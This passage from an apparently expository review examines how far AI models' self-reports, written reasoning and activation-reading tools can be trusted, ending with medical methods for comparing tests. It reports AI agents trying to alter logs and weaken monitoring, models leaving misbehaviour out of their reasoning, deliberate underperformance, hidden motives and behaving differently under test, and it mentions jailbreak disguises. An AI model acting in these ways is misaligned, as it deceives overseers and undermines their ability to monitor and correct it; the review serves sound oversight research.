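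The measure was the normalised gain, (*a*₁ − *a*₀)/(1 − *a*₀), where *a*₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ its accuracy with it. If accuracy rises from 80% to 85%, the gain is 25%, because the error rate has fallen by a quarter. The gain ranged from 11% to 37% across the models in the study. Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were badly misleading.

Explanations by other models, even stronger ones, helped the predictor less than the model's own did. This is the study's most important comparison because it separates what a model reveals about itself from what any competent observer could infer. But the result is an average, and an auditor who relies on a single explanation can't tell from its wording whether it is among the misleading 5% to 15%.

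Models do poorly at recognising their own writing, a task that looks easier. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes a pilot study in which four commercial models judged whether German chat messages came from a person or an AI. Two of the models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had written the AI messages. With each of five prompts, GPT-5.4 labelled at most 7% of its own messages as AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 at most 14%.

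The models also rated their confidence that a message came from an AI, and the larger models' ratings were more informative than their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 rated a random AI message above a random human one between 69% and 90% of the time, depending on the prompt, where guessing would give 50%. An investigator who had asked only for a verdict would have concluded that Opus couldn't tell the two apart. GPT-5.4 rated the AI message higher between 53% and 73% of the time. The smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, did so only 20% to 34% of the time, so it tended to rate human messages higher.

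### What a model represents and what it reports

A model may fail to report a fact because it doesn't represent the fact, or because it doesn't use that representation when answering. Confidence ratings can't distinguish between these explanations for GPT-5.4-mini, and only OpenAI can examine that model's activations. Laubrock therefore used six open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters for his main experiments. He used two versions of each: the base model, which has only learned to continue text, and the post-trained model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant.

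The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 segments of newspaper articles and 238 summaries of textbook chapters. Each human text had AI counterparts on the same subject. For each text, Laubrock asked the model in German whether a human or an AI had written it, and compared the probabilities of the two possible answers rather than just taking the more likely one. He put the options in both orders and averaged the results. He also trained probes on the activations at the end of the prompt, and ordinary classifiers on how often each word occurred in the text.

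The table shows how often each method ranked a random AI text above a random human one. These figures were converted from the study's measure, and those for probes and answers are medians across models.

| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 89% | 83% | 44% | 31% |
| Newspaper segments | at least 99% | 97% | 51% | 44% |
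| Textbook summaries | at least 99% | over 99% | 56% | 49% |

The models' activations distinguished human from AI text well, but the models' answers were close to guessing or worse. A tendency to answer "human" can't explain results below 50%, because it would shift the answers to all texts equally and leave their ranking unchanged. Features typical of human messages must have pushed the answers towards "AI". Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI writing in the chat messages, although in that collection these features were more typical of human messages.

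The one-word answers did not reveal even this. In 23 of 36 combinations of model and text type, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. OLMo 2, a base model, answered "AI" for 89% of the chat messages when the options were in one order and for none when the order was reversed.

Detecting AI writing didn't require a white-box tool, since the word counts did as well as the probes or better without using a language model. The probes were useful for locating the failure between the model's representation of the text and its answer, which neither the word counts nor the answers could have done. Even so, a probe is not a reliable standard of truth. When Laubrock applied probes trained on the newspaper segments to the chat messages, they ranked the messages in the wrong order in the Gemma and Qwen models.

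Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons. The average fall was 0.34 on a scale called *d*′, where 0 means guessing. For a model near 50% in the table, that is a fall of roughly ten percentage points. When two other wordings of the prompt were included, the average fall was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall with every wording. An auditor who tested one model with one prompt could easily have concluded that post-training made the answers better.

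Laubrock then looked for where this change acts. He ran two versions of the same model on the same prompt and copied activations from one into the other at selected positions. From the middle layers onward, copying activations at the question's positions transferred the change in the answers, but copying them at the text's positions did not. In the two models he examined this way, post-training had mostly changed how the model used its representation of the text when answering.

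Post-training can also make a model's reports more accurate. Laubrock asked the same models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes separated true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use this information in their answers until they were post-trained. A poor self-report from a base model is therefore weak evidence about the assistant built from it, and vice versa.

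With 16 labelled examples in the prompt, scores on the authorship questions rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases for the chat messages and 4 of 6 for the textbook summaries. Giving only two examples hardly helped. Laubrock also trained OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 correctly labelled news articles. This improved its answers on the newspaper and textbook texts but reversed them on the chat messages. Training a model to report what it represents may therefore teach it a shortcut that fails on other material.

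Most of this evidence bears on self-reports only indirectly. Whether an AI wrote a text is a fact about the model's input, and a model might report its own reasons more or less accurately than such facts. But Laubrock cites a closer case from Zhou and colleagues, in which models represented whether they had written a text and still failed to report it. The main experiments also used small models, and the confidence ratings in the pilot suggest that larger ones may report more of what they represent.

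### Reasoning that models leave unwritten

A model writes its reasoning before it answers and often uses that reasoning to reach the answer, so reading it avoids one weakness of questioning the model afterwards. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) states that monitoring this reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which an observer can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

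Researchers suspected early on that this advantage might not last. In 2025 Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended investing in the method but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and could be fragile. The evidence was still encouraging in March 2026, when OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that the leading reasoning models were poor at shaping their written reasoning when instructed to, so they would have had difficulty deliberately keeping something out of it.

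By December, however, AISI had found that several properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than its researchers had anticipated, Taylor and colleagues write. One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. AISI gave models maths problems to solve without written working and rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need. Earlier models had solved problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to Ifeng Technology.

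AISI also explicitly instructed models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content in ordinary use, without such instructions.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured the same two abilities, solving problems without written reasoning and controlling what the reasoning contains, and investigated what affects them. Models tended to be better at solving problems without written reasoning when their base model had lower perplexity, meaning it was less uncertain on average about the next token. Some changes to the network's architecture were also associated with more of this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text written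 by other models can increase control over the reasoning.

This is a problem for anyone who relies on visible reasoning, because developers lower perplexity to make better models. The LessWrong writer draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading laboratories to publish such evidence for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

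Wang, Low and colleagues rightly call the two abilities imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out its steps, and one that can omit a reason when told to may never do so unprompted. There is more direct evidence for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's system card, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning does.

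The decline is uneven. Ifeng Technology reports that OpenAI's agents have tried to alter logs of their own runs and weaken the monitoring of work inside the company, but that their reasoning in those cases was still transparent. AISI considers monitoring most useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning to carry out. An investigator can therefore trust the written reasoning behind a long, difficult plan more than the reasoning behind a quick choice, which the model could have made without writing anything.

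Anthropic's interpretability team has cited the same trend as a reason for changing its work. The team used to aim mainly for a full account of the mechanisms inside neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within 18 months, including methods for detecting misaligned thinking that a model doesn't put into words. He expects black-box monitoring to get worse as models do more of their thinking internally. His examples are Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and GPT-6 Astra, whose reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

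That is a sound argument for developing white-box monitors, but it isn't evidence that they work. When a model's reasoning is less informative, these monitors have a weaker baseline to beat, and they may still fail to beat it.

Developers may also be able to train models to produce more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training that encourages a model to keep as much information as possible about its coming output in its written reasoning. The researchers first tried this on models whose reasoning they had made less informative, for instance by training them to compress it, and recovered much of what had been lost. When they applied the training to undamaged models, monitors predicted safety-related behaviour better on three benchmarks. Some monitors read the reasoning and others probed activations, so the same training can help both approaches. However,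 the training rewards reasoning that lets an observer predict the output, and such reasoning does not necessarily state what caused that output.

### Checks on a self-report

The most direct check is to change the cause the model named, as in the ten-field example. If the answer stays the same, that counts against the explanation. But two conditions may each be enough to produce the answer, so the investigator should also change the stated reasons together.

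Causes that the model didn't mention also need to be tested by changing the prompt. Chen and colleagues could tell that models had left out a hint only because they had run each question with and without it. Suppose a model recommends a supplier in 28 of 30 samples and gives the price as its reason. If it still recommends that supplier in 27 of 30 samples when the price doubles, but in only 5 of 30 when the supplier's name changes, the price poorly explains its choice. With 30 samples of each version, a difference of less than about 25 percentage points can easily be due to chance.

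Editing a prompt can have side effects, such as making it look more like a test. A second edit, of similar size, to a detail that should be irrelevant shows how much the answer changes after any edit.

When a model's explanation implies a general rule, an investigator can measure how much it improves predictions of the model's answers in new cases, compared with predictions made without it, as Mayne and colleagues did. To learn whether the model has contributed any self-knowledge, the investigator also needs to test predictions made using another model's explanation of the same answers.

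Asking the question again in other words and with the options reversed takes little effort. Two prompts would have been enough to show that OLMo 2's answers, which swung from 89% to none, were worthless. Consistent answers prove much less than inconsistent ones, since a model can repeat the same false reason in every wording. If the answers are consistent but uninformative, a confidence rating or the probabilities of the possible answers may reveal a preference that the verdict doesn't show, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6.

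The investigator should also question a comparable model that lacks the suspected behaviour, where one exists. With the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues built, models that did not deliberately underperform still reported doing so, about half as often as models that did.

A useful check on written reasoning is to make the model answer without it. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the written steps, so their omission of a possible cause is only weak evidence that the cause had no effect. If the model can no longer do the task, it needed the steps, and they are more likely to include what affected its answer.

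None of these checks helps if the model behaves differently whenever someone is checking. An investigator can look for this by adding obvious signs of a test to some prompts, removing them from others and comparing the behaviour. If the behaviour differs, testing affects the model, and its account of what it does under test may not apply elsewhere. If the behaviour is the same, testing may have no effect, or the model may have recognised both versions as tests. Records of the model's ordinary use can help to distinguish these two possibilities, because real users wrote those prompts.

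## Do tools that put activations into words tell more than asking the model?

Laubrock's probes could test only for properties that a researcher had chosen and labelled in advance. Several newer tools avoid this restriction by using a second language model, the describer, to put the activations of the first model, the target, into plain language. An investigator can then ask about the activations much as they would question the target itself. The extra work is worthwhile only if the investigator learns more than they would by questioning the target.

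### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a copy of the target that researchers have trained to answer questions about the target's activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, give it a prompt that contains a row of placeholder tokens and then a question, such as whether a text is positive. After the oracle's second layer, they add one of the target's activation vectors, *v*, to the vector *h* at each placeholder:

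*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ *v* / ‖*v*‖

The scaling makes the added vector as long as *h*, so activations from different layers arrive at a similar strength.

The oracle learns from about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, the target talks to a user under instructions, such as to act like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions about those instructions. In the second, the oracle answers yes-or-no questions about texts from seven standard collections. In the third, it predicts up to 20 tokens that came before or after the ones whose activations it received, so any text can be used. Training an oracle for a model with 8 billion parameters took only 10 hours on a high-end chip.

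The main test used the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues, whose activations the oracle had never seen in training. After a direct question, the oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, about three times as often as the best earlier method. An auditor who only read the model's hints had done twice as well as the oracle. For the encoded instruction, the oracle scored 59 out of 100, ahead of the earlier white-box tools but far behind questioning.

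### Predictive concept decoders

An oracle's answer doesn't show which part of the activations it came from. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, addresses this by reducing the activations to a short list of concepts. An encoder measures how strongly each of 32,768 learned directions, or concepts, is present in the activation at each token, and keeps only the 16 strongest. A decoder, a copy of the target model with a small set of extra weights, receives only those concepts and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so its list has to be useful for many different questions.

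The researchers first split web text into stretches of 16 tokens. The target reads two consecutive stretches, the encoder compresses the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. This training requires no labels. They then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as whether the user is married.

The researchers compared the decoder with direct questions to the target, Llama-3.1-8B, in three situations. One involved jailbreaks that disguised requests for dangerous instructions in various ways. When a request was disguised as a dream, the decoder identified the harmful action in 50% of its answers, while every other method did so in less than 30%. For another disguise, removing the limit of 16 concepts more than tripled the decoder's success. The limit makes an answer easier to trace, but it can exclude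 concepts the investigator needs.

In the second situation, the user asked for something like the 9,950th prime number and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When the researchers asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a clever calculation method. The decoder revealed the hint much more often than Llama did, but anyone could have found the hint by reading the prompt.

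The third test is stronger evidence because the text contained no clue to the concepts being tested. Llama read only the message "Hi." while the researchers added vectors for concepts such as oceans or denim to its activations. The decoder named a directly relevant concept much more often than Llama did when asked what it was thinking about.

### Natural language autoencoders

Oracles and concept decoders answer questions, so an investigator has to know what to ask. A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one built from two copies of the target model. The verbaliser turns an activation *h* into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation *ĥ*. A description counts as good if *ĥ*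 is close to *h*.

Training has two stages:

1. Claude summarises snippets of text. The verbaliser learns to produce each summary from the activation at the snippet's last token, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this stage, the verbaliser writes nonsense.
2. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation. Reinforcement learning rewards those that lead to a smaller error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖, while the reconstructor trains on the same descriptions. A penalty for moving far from the first stage keeps the text readable.

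The researchers measured success as the share of variance explained, 1 − E‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² / E‖*h* − *h̄*‖², where *h̄* is the average activation and E is an average over many activations. This share was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

The main test was the auditing game from Marks and colleagues, using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a hidden motive. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with the tool discovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data. Auditors without this tool succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

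The tool has also helped explain behaviour that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message in English. The tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, which suggested that the model had classified the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

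### Where a correct description can come from

Suppose the target processes the words "United States" and the describer, given the target's activations, correctly names the currency as the dollar. The target may have retrieved the dollar, and the describer may have found it in the activations. Or the describer may have recovered only the words "United States" and supplied the dollar from its own training. An investigator learns about the target only in the first case. The second is a form of the elicitation confounder, because the describer could have given the same answer from the text alone.

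*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate these possibilities. It defines privileged information as information accessible from a model's internals but not by prompting. The paper tests two older methods, Patchscopes and latent interpretation tuning (LIT). Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no special training, while LIT, the direct predecessor of activation oracles, trains the describer on questions and answers.

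Their control gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations. Across six kinds of fact, such as currencies and athletes' sports, Llama averaged 64% correct from the text alone, the same as LIT, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral, another small model, the averages were 68% for the text alone, 61% for LIT and 27% for Patchscopes. The researchers then trained a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations. When Llama answered from the reconstruction, it was at least as accurate as LIT for four of the six kinds of fact.

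These results show that the usual tests can't detect privileged information, but describers might still convey it. To check, Li and colleagues trained target models on facts about invented people and gave them prompts containing only a person's name. LIT named the country of origin 72% of the time when the facts matched what the names suggested, but only 3% of the time when the facts were shuffled among the people. When the countries, foods and other attributes were themselves invented, both methods scored zero on everything.

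They also ran the reverse test, in which the describer had learned the invented facts and the target had not. A describer that reported only what the target had learned should have failed, but LIT gave the "correct" answer 12% to 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from a small set of invented values. The rest would be facts the describer had learned itself and attributed to the target.

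### Controls for the describer's knowledge

To find out where the information in a description comes from, an investigator can give the same describer only the text, give it activations from a different model that lacks the fact, or test it on facts that the target knows and the describer doesn't.

The text-only control is the easiest to run, but few results include it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on the five tasks they use to track training. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports one result that passes this control. The task was to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to abandon a line of reasoning. An oracle given the last 50 activations averaged 2.10 out of 5, better than Qwen's own answers from the full text. With only the last activation, the oracle scored 1.26.

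In a more extensive comparison, Bazzani and Mossing (2026, *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*) asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost all of the 32 wordings of the question they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its activations than when it read the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen was with either. An investigator with access to a stronger model would therefore have learned more by showing it the text.

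Even Qwen's improvement may not come entirely from its activations. The verbaliser was trained on summaries written by a larger Claude model, and Qwen was given dozens of descriptions of each document. A fairer control would be to train a copy of Qwen to write such summaries from the text, then give Qwen an equal number of them.

For the second control, the different model should be a close relative of the target. Li and colleagues trained Ministral to describe Llama's activations, and it got 0% to 20% of the facts right, while a Llama describer got 41% to 84% right. Cywiński and colleagues made the right kind of comparison by taking readouts from the original model without the secret, though for older tools.

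Activation oracles pass the third control most clearly. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with invented people and shuffled facts, using an oracle trained only on the original model. On the open models, the oracles were about 14% accurate, compared with about 5% for an untrained describer, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The prompt contained only a name, so the oracles must have extracted some privileged information, which the fine-tuned models had added to what was in the prompt. However, the fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about the same facts correctly, so asking them would have revealed far more of that information.

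The auditing game doesn't pass this control. The verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained information about the hidden motive, and its descriptions may have come from those weights rather than from the activations. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive, but it matters to anyone who treats a description as a reading of a particular activation. Running the same verbaliser on activations from the original Haiku 3.5 would show how often it mentions the motive regardless.

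The table compares the main results.

| Test | Could the text alone give the answer? | Could the describer already know it? | Compared with asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle, secret word | No | No | Better than a direct question, worse than asking for hints |
| Oracle, invented people | No | No | Much worse |
| Concept decoder, secret hint | Yes | No | Better |
| Concept decoder, added concept | No | No | Better |
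| Autoencoder, hidden motive | No | Yes | Better |
| Autoencoder, facts about a writer | Yes, for a stronger model | In part | Better than asking Qwen, worse than asking Opus 4.8 |

### Invented details and the builders' reply

Tools that put activations into words also make things up. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that activation oracles often gave answers too vague to be proved wrong, and confidently invented details when pressed to be specific. Many of their apparent successes could have come from paraphrasing nearby text.

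Natural language autoencoders have a similar problem, and their training doesn't necessarily correct it. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* compares two trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one starting from Claude's usual summaries and the other from summaries Claude was told to make false. After training, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, although 99.3% of the second one's claims were false or implausible. Even in the first, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a description is true. One likely reason the second did so well is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last words of the text correctly, which may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

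That experiment used a small model and little data. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 is more accurate, though only 24% of its claims about a text's details were judged plausible, compared with 64% of its claims about the theme. Nobody can check its claims about the model's thinking in the same way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who built the tool, accept the criticism and recommend looking for themes that recur across neighbouring tokens, checking factual claims against the text, and confirming important findings with another method. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", for example, they changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse and used the reconstructor to turn the edit into a steering direction. The model's rhyme changed accordingly about half the time. The experiment is good evidence for that description, which by itself supplied only a hypothesis.

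Bauer and colleagues reply that some of the oracles' failures come from how researchers score them. On one test for flattery, an oracle nearly always answered "no" and so got 50% right. But its relative preference for "yes" was stronger for a flattering case than for an ordinary one 83% of the time. They also recommend asking each question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases had such an answer.

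Bazzani and Mossing reduced false claims by rewarding accuracy during a short final stage of training. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also give two reasons for not asking a model whether it thought it was being tested. The model could reread the conversation and notice clues it had missed, and it might not answer honestly. The second reason is stronger, because the first problem also affects the verbaliser, a language model that can draw conclusions that weren't in the activation. To check their measurements, they rewrote test prompts to be more realistic, and the verbaliser's descriptions then mentioned testing less often.

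For other questions, the activations may add little. Bazzani and Mossing tested whether descriptions reveal that a misleading hint caused a wrong answer, which depends on what the model would have done without the hint. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would do in other circumstances. This would also explain why such tools did not help predictors judge the effect of an edited prompt in tests by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues.

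## How does medicine decide whether a cheap test can replace an expensive one?

Doctors often have to decide whether a cheap or painless test can replace an expensive or invasive one. Psychologists who compared clinicians with formulas could wait to see which prediction came true, but a doctor may never learn the true value of what a test measures. For example, it is difficult to safely take a direct measurement of how much blood a patient's heart pumps with each beat, so researchers compare a new indirect method with an older one that is also imperfect. Anyone estimating how often an ordinary language model flatters its users has the same problem, because nobody planted the behaviour or knows its true rate.

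### Why correlation does not show agreement

To compare two methods of measurement, medical researchers used to measure the same patients with both and report the correlation between the readings. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, explained why correlation doesn't measure agreement. On a graph of one method's readings against the other's, the correlation is perfect if the points lie on any rising straight line, but the methods agree only if the points lie on the line where both readings are equal.

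Two sets of measurements can correlate perfectly and still disagree. For example, calipers measure the fat under the skin by pinching a fold, which contains two thicknesses of fat. If one researcher records the full reading and another records half of it, the correlation is 1, but the first researcher's figures are all twice the second's.

Correlation also depends on how much the people in the sample differ. Bland used a large meter and a mini meter to measure how fast 17 colleagues and relatives could breathe out. The correlation between the meters was .94 overall, but .88 among people below 500 litres a minute and .90 among those above. The meters can't agree less well in both halves of the group than in the whole. Similarly, a researcher who tests some models with a very strong habit and others with none will find a high correlation between almost any two reasonable ways of measuring that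 habit.

### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman recommend analyzing the differences between the two methods' readings. The researcher plots each difference against the average of the two readings, which is the best available estimate of the true value. Plotting it against only one method's reading would create a false trend, because that reading is also used to calculate the difference.

The mean of the differences, *d*, shows whether one method gives systematically higher readings. Their standard deviation, *s*, shows how much the disagreement varies from case to case. The limits of agreement are

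*d* − 1.96*s* and *d* + 1.96*s*.

About 95% of differences fall between these limits if the differences roughly follow a normal distribution and don't grow or shrink along the scale.

The two meters differed by only 2.1 litres a minute on average, but the standard deviation of the differences was 38.8. One meter could therefore read almost 80 litres a minute above or below the other, which is too much for treating patients. A device that measures blood oxygen without a blood sample gave readings 0.42 percentage points lower on average than the existing monitor, with limits of −2.0 and 2.8. This average difference was statistically significant, but Bland and Altman considered the limits narrow enough for the new device to replace the old one.

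How much disagreement between two tests is acceptable depends on which differences would change a decision. Statistics can't determine this, and researchers should ideally settle it before they collect the data. The Bland–Altman method for measuring disagreement has become standard. *Statistical Methods Used to Test for Agreement of Medical Instruments*, a systematic review from 2012, found that 85% of the studies it covered used the method.

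### Ten models measured in two ways

Suppose a company uses a probe to measure how often its models flatter users, and wants to know whether questioning could replace the probe. The company gives each of ten models 1,000 prompts in which a user states a mistaken opinion. It counts the answers that endorse the mistake (questioning) and the answers during which the probe detects flattery (the white-box method). It decides in advance that differences of up to 5 percentage points between the two methods don't matter. The invented results below are percentages of prompts.

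| Model | Questioning | Probe | Average | Probe minus questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| D | 8 | 14 | 11 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 24 | 17 | 14 |
| F | 12 | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| G | 15 | 34 | 24.5 | 19 |
| H | 18 | 32 | 25 | 14 |
| I | 20 | 45 | 32.5 | 25 |
| J | 26 | 47 | 36.5 | 21 |

The correlation is .97, but the mean difference is 12 points and the standard deviation of the differences is 7.9. The limits of agreement are 12 ± 1.96 × 7.9, or −3.5 and 27.5 points, so the methods are not interchangeable. If the company refused to release models that flattered users more than 20% of the time, it would hold back five based on the probe and one based on questioning.

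The differences also grow with the average, from a few points for models A and B to more than 20 for I and J. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* explains that such a trend appears whenever one method's readings vary more than the other's. To correct for it, Bland and Altman recommend taking logarithms of the readings before subtracting. The difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a ratio, so the results convert back into ratios. Here the probe's figure is typically 2.0 times the one from questioning, with limits of 1.2 and 3.3 times.

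The company could therefore halve the probe's figures. The mean difference would then be zero and the limits −3.9 and 3.9, within the 5 points it had allowed. But ten models are too few to be sure that the limits are this narrow. The standard error of each limit is about √(3*s*²/*n*), and with the new *s* of 1.97 the 95% confidence interval for the upper limit runs from 1.4 to 6.3. The company also chose the conversion after seeing these ten models, so it should check the conversion on others.

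Even perfect agreement after halving would not show which scale is right. The probe may be detecting ordinary politeness, or questioning may miss flattery that doesn't endorse the user's mistake.

### Repeatability

Two methods can't agree closely if either one gives different results when repeated. Suppose their errors are independent and have variances σ₁² and σ₂². The difference between two readings by the first method then has variance 2σ₁², and the difference between two readings by the second has variance 2σ₂². Even if both methods measure exactly the same thing, the difference between a reading by one and a reading by the other has variance σ₁² + σ₂², the average of those two figures. Any real difference in what they measure adds to this.

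Bland measured everyone twice with each meter. The standard deviation of the differences between repeats was 21.6 litres a minute for the large meter and 28.2 for the mini meter. If this variation were the only source of disagreement, the standard deviation of the differences between the meters would have been about √((21.6² + 28.2²)/2), or 25, and the limits of agreement about ±50. The observed limits were almost 30 litres a minute wider on each side, so variation between repeats explains only part of the disagreement.

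The same calculation shows how many answers an investigator needs. If a model flatters users 20% of the time, an estimate from 100 independent answers has a standard error of 4 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has 95% limits of ±11 points. With 1,000 answers each, the limits narrow to ±3.5 points. A study that compared questioning with a white-box tool on 100 answers each could therefore find them 10 points apart even if both measured the same thing.

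A repeat has to let everything vary that would vary in practice. If the investigator removes the randomness from sampling and sends an identical prompt, the answer will hardly change, although a slight rewording might change it a lot. If both methods analyse the same sampled answers, they share the same random variation and may agree with each other more closely than either would with results from a fresh sample. Investigator agents also need repeat runs. Wang and colleagues ran one five times on the same Pando model, and its results varied so much that no other method could have agreed with them closely.

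### Comparing yes-or-no tests

Many tests give a yes-or-no result instead of a number. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. Researchers calculate both by comparing the test's results with those of a reference standard, the best available way of establishing who has the condition. For a hidden behaviour in language models, sensitivity is the share of models with the behaviour that a method flags, and specificity is the share of models without it that the method does not flag.

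The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) gives an invented example with 220 people, 51 of whom have a condition. Everyone takes an old test, a new test and the reference standard.

| Result | People with the condition | People without it |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 39 | 1 |
| Only the new test positive | 5 | 0 |
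| Only the old test positive | 1 | 3 |
| Both tests negative | 6 | 165 |

Of the 51 people with the condition, the new test detects 44, a sensitivity of 86%, and the old test detects 40, a sensitivity of 78%. The tests agree on 45 of these people, so the difference in sensitivity comes only from the other six. The new test alone detects five of them and the old test alone detects one, so the difference is (5 − 1)/51, or about 8 percentage points.

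McNemar's test uses the same fact. If the tests were equally sensitive, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either test, like a coin toss. Six tosses split at least as unevenly as five to one 22% of the time (14/64), so the gap could easily be luck.

Researchers have to count people with and without the condition separately when they do this. The two tests gave different results for nine people, and the new test was correct for eight of them. Pooling the two groups hides this difference in accuracy, because five people tested positive only on the new test and four only on the old one. Likewise, in an audit, a method that often flags innocent models could produce as many positive results as a method that correctly identifies guilty ones.

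### Showing that a cheap test is good enough

The 22% does not show that the two tests are equally sensitive. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly 1 point in favour of the old test to 17 points in favour of the new one. The interval is approximate because there were only six disagreements, but it clearly includes differences that would matter to patients.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial that made this mistake when comparing octreotide with another treatment for bleeding from swollen veins. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients, but recruited 100. That gave them a 5% chance of a significant result if the treatments differed enough to matter. They found no significant difference and reported that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included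 differences in the cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

To show that a cheap test is good enough, researchers first choose a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of accuracy they would accept in return for the savings. They then calculate a confidence interval for the cheap test's accuracy minus the expensive test's. If the margin is 5 points, the whole interval must lie above −5. A cheap test with an interval from −4 to −1 would therefore pass despite being significantly less accurate, while one with an interval from −12 to 10 would fail even though the difference isn't significant. To claim equivalence, the whole interval must lie between −5 and 5.

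Almost any test would pass if the margin were wide enough. The European Medicines Agency's guideline for drug trials therefore requires the margin to be justified on both clinical and statistical grounds, and it gives no general rule for choosing one. For a method of finding hidden behaviour, the margin should depend on how much harm a missed case would do. For example, a developer might accept a method that misses a few more models that use too many tables, but not one that misses a few more that sabotage code.

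Proving non-inferiority takes many cases. If two tests disagree on a share *q* of *n* cases and each is right equally often, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy extends about 1.96√(*q*/*n*) on either side of zero. In the FDA's example, the tests disagree on about 12% of people with the condition, so keeping the interval within 5 points of zero would take about 185 cases. AuditBench has 56 models. At the same rate of disagreement, with one verdict per model, the interval would extend about 9 points each way. Questioning and a white-box tool could therefore differ substantially in accuracy even if they "did equally well" on a few dozen models.

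### Replacing, screening and adding

How a new test should be compared with an existing one also depends on its intended use. *Comparative accuracy* (Bossuyt, Irwig and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes tests that replace the existing one, tests that screen patients before it, and tests that doctors add after it.

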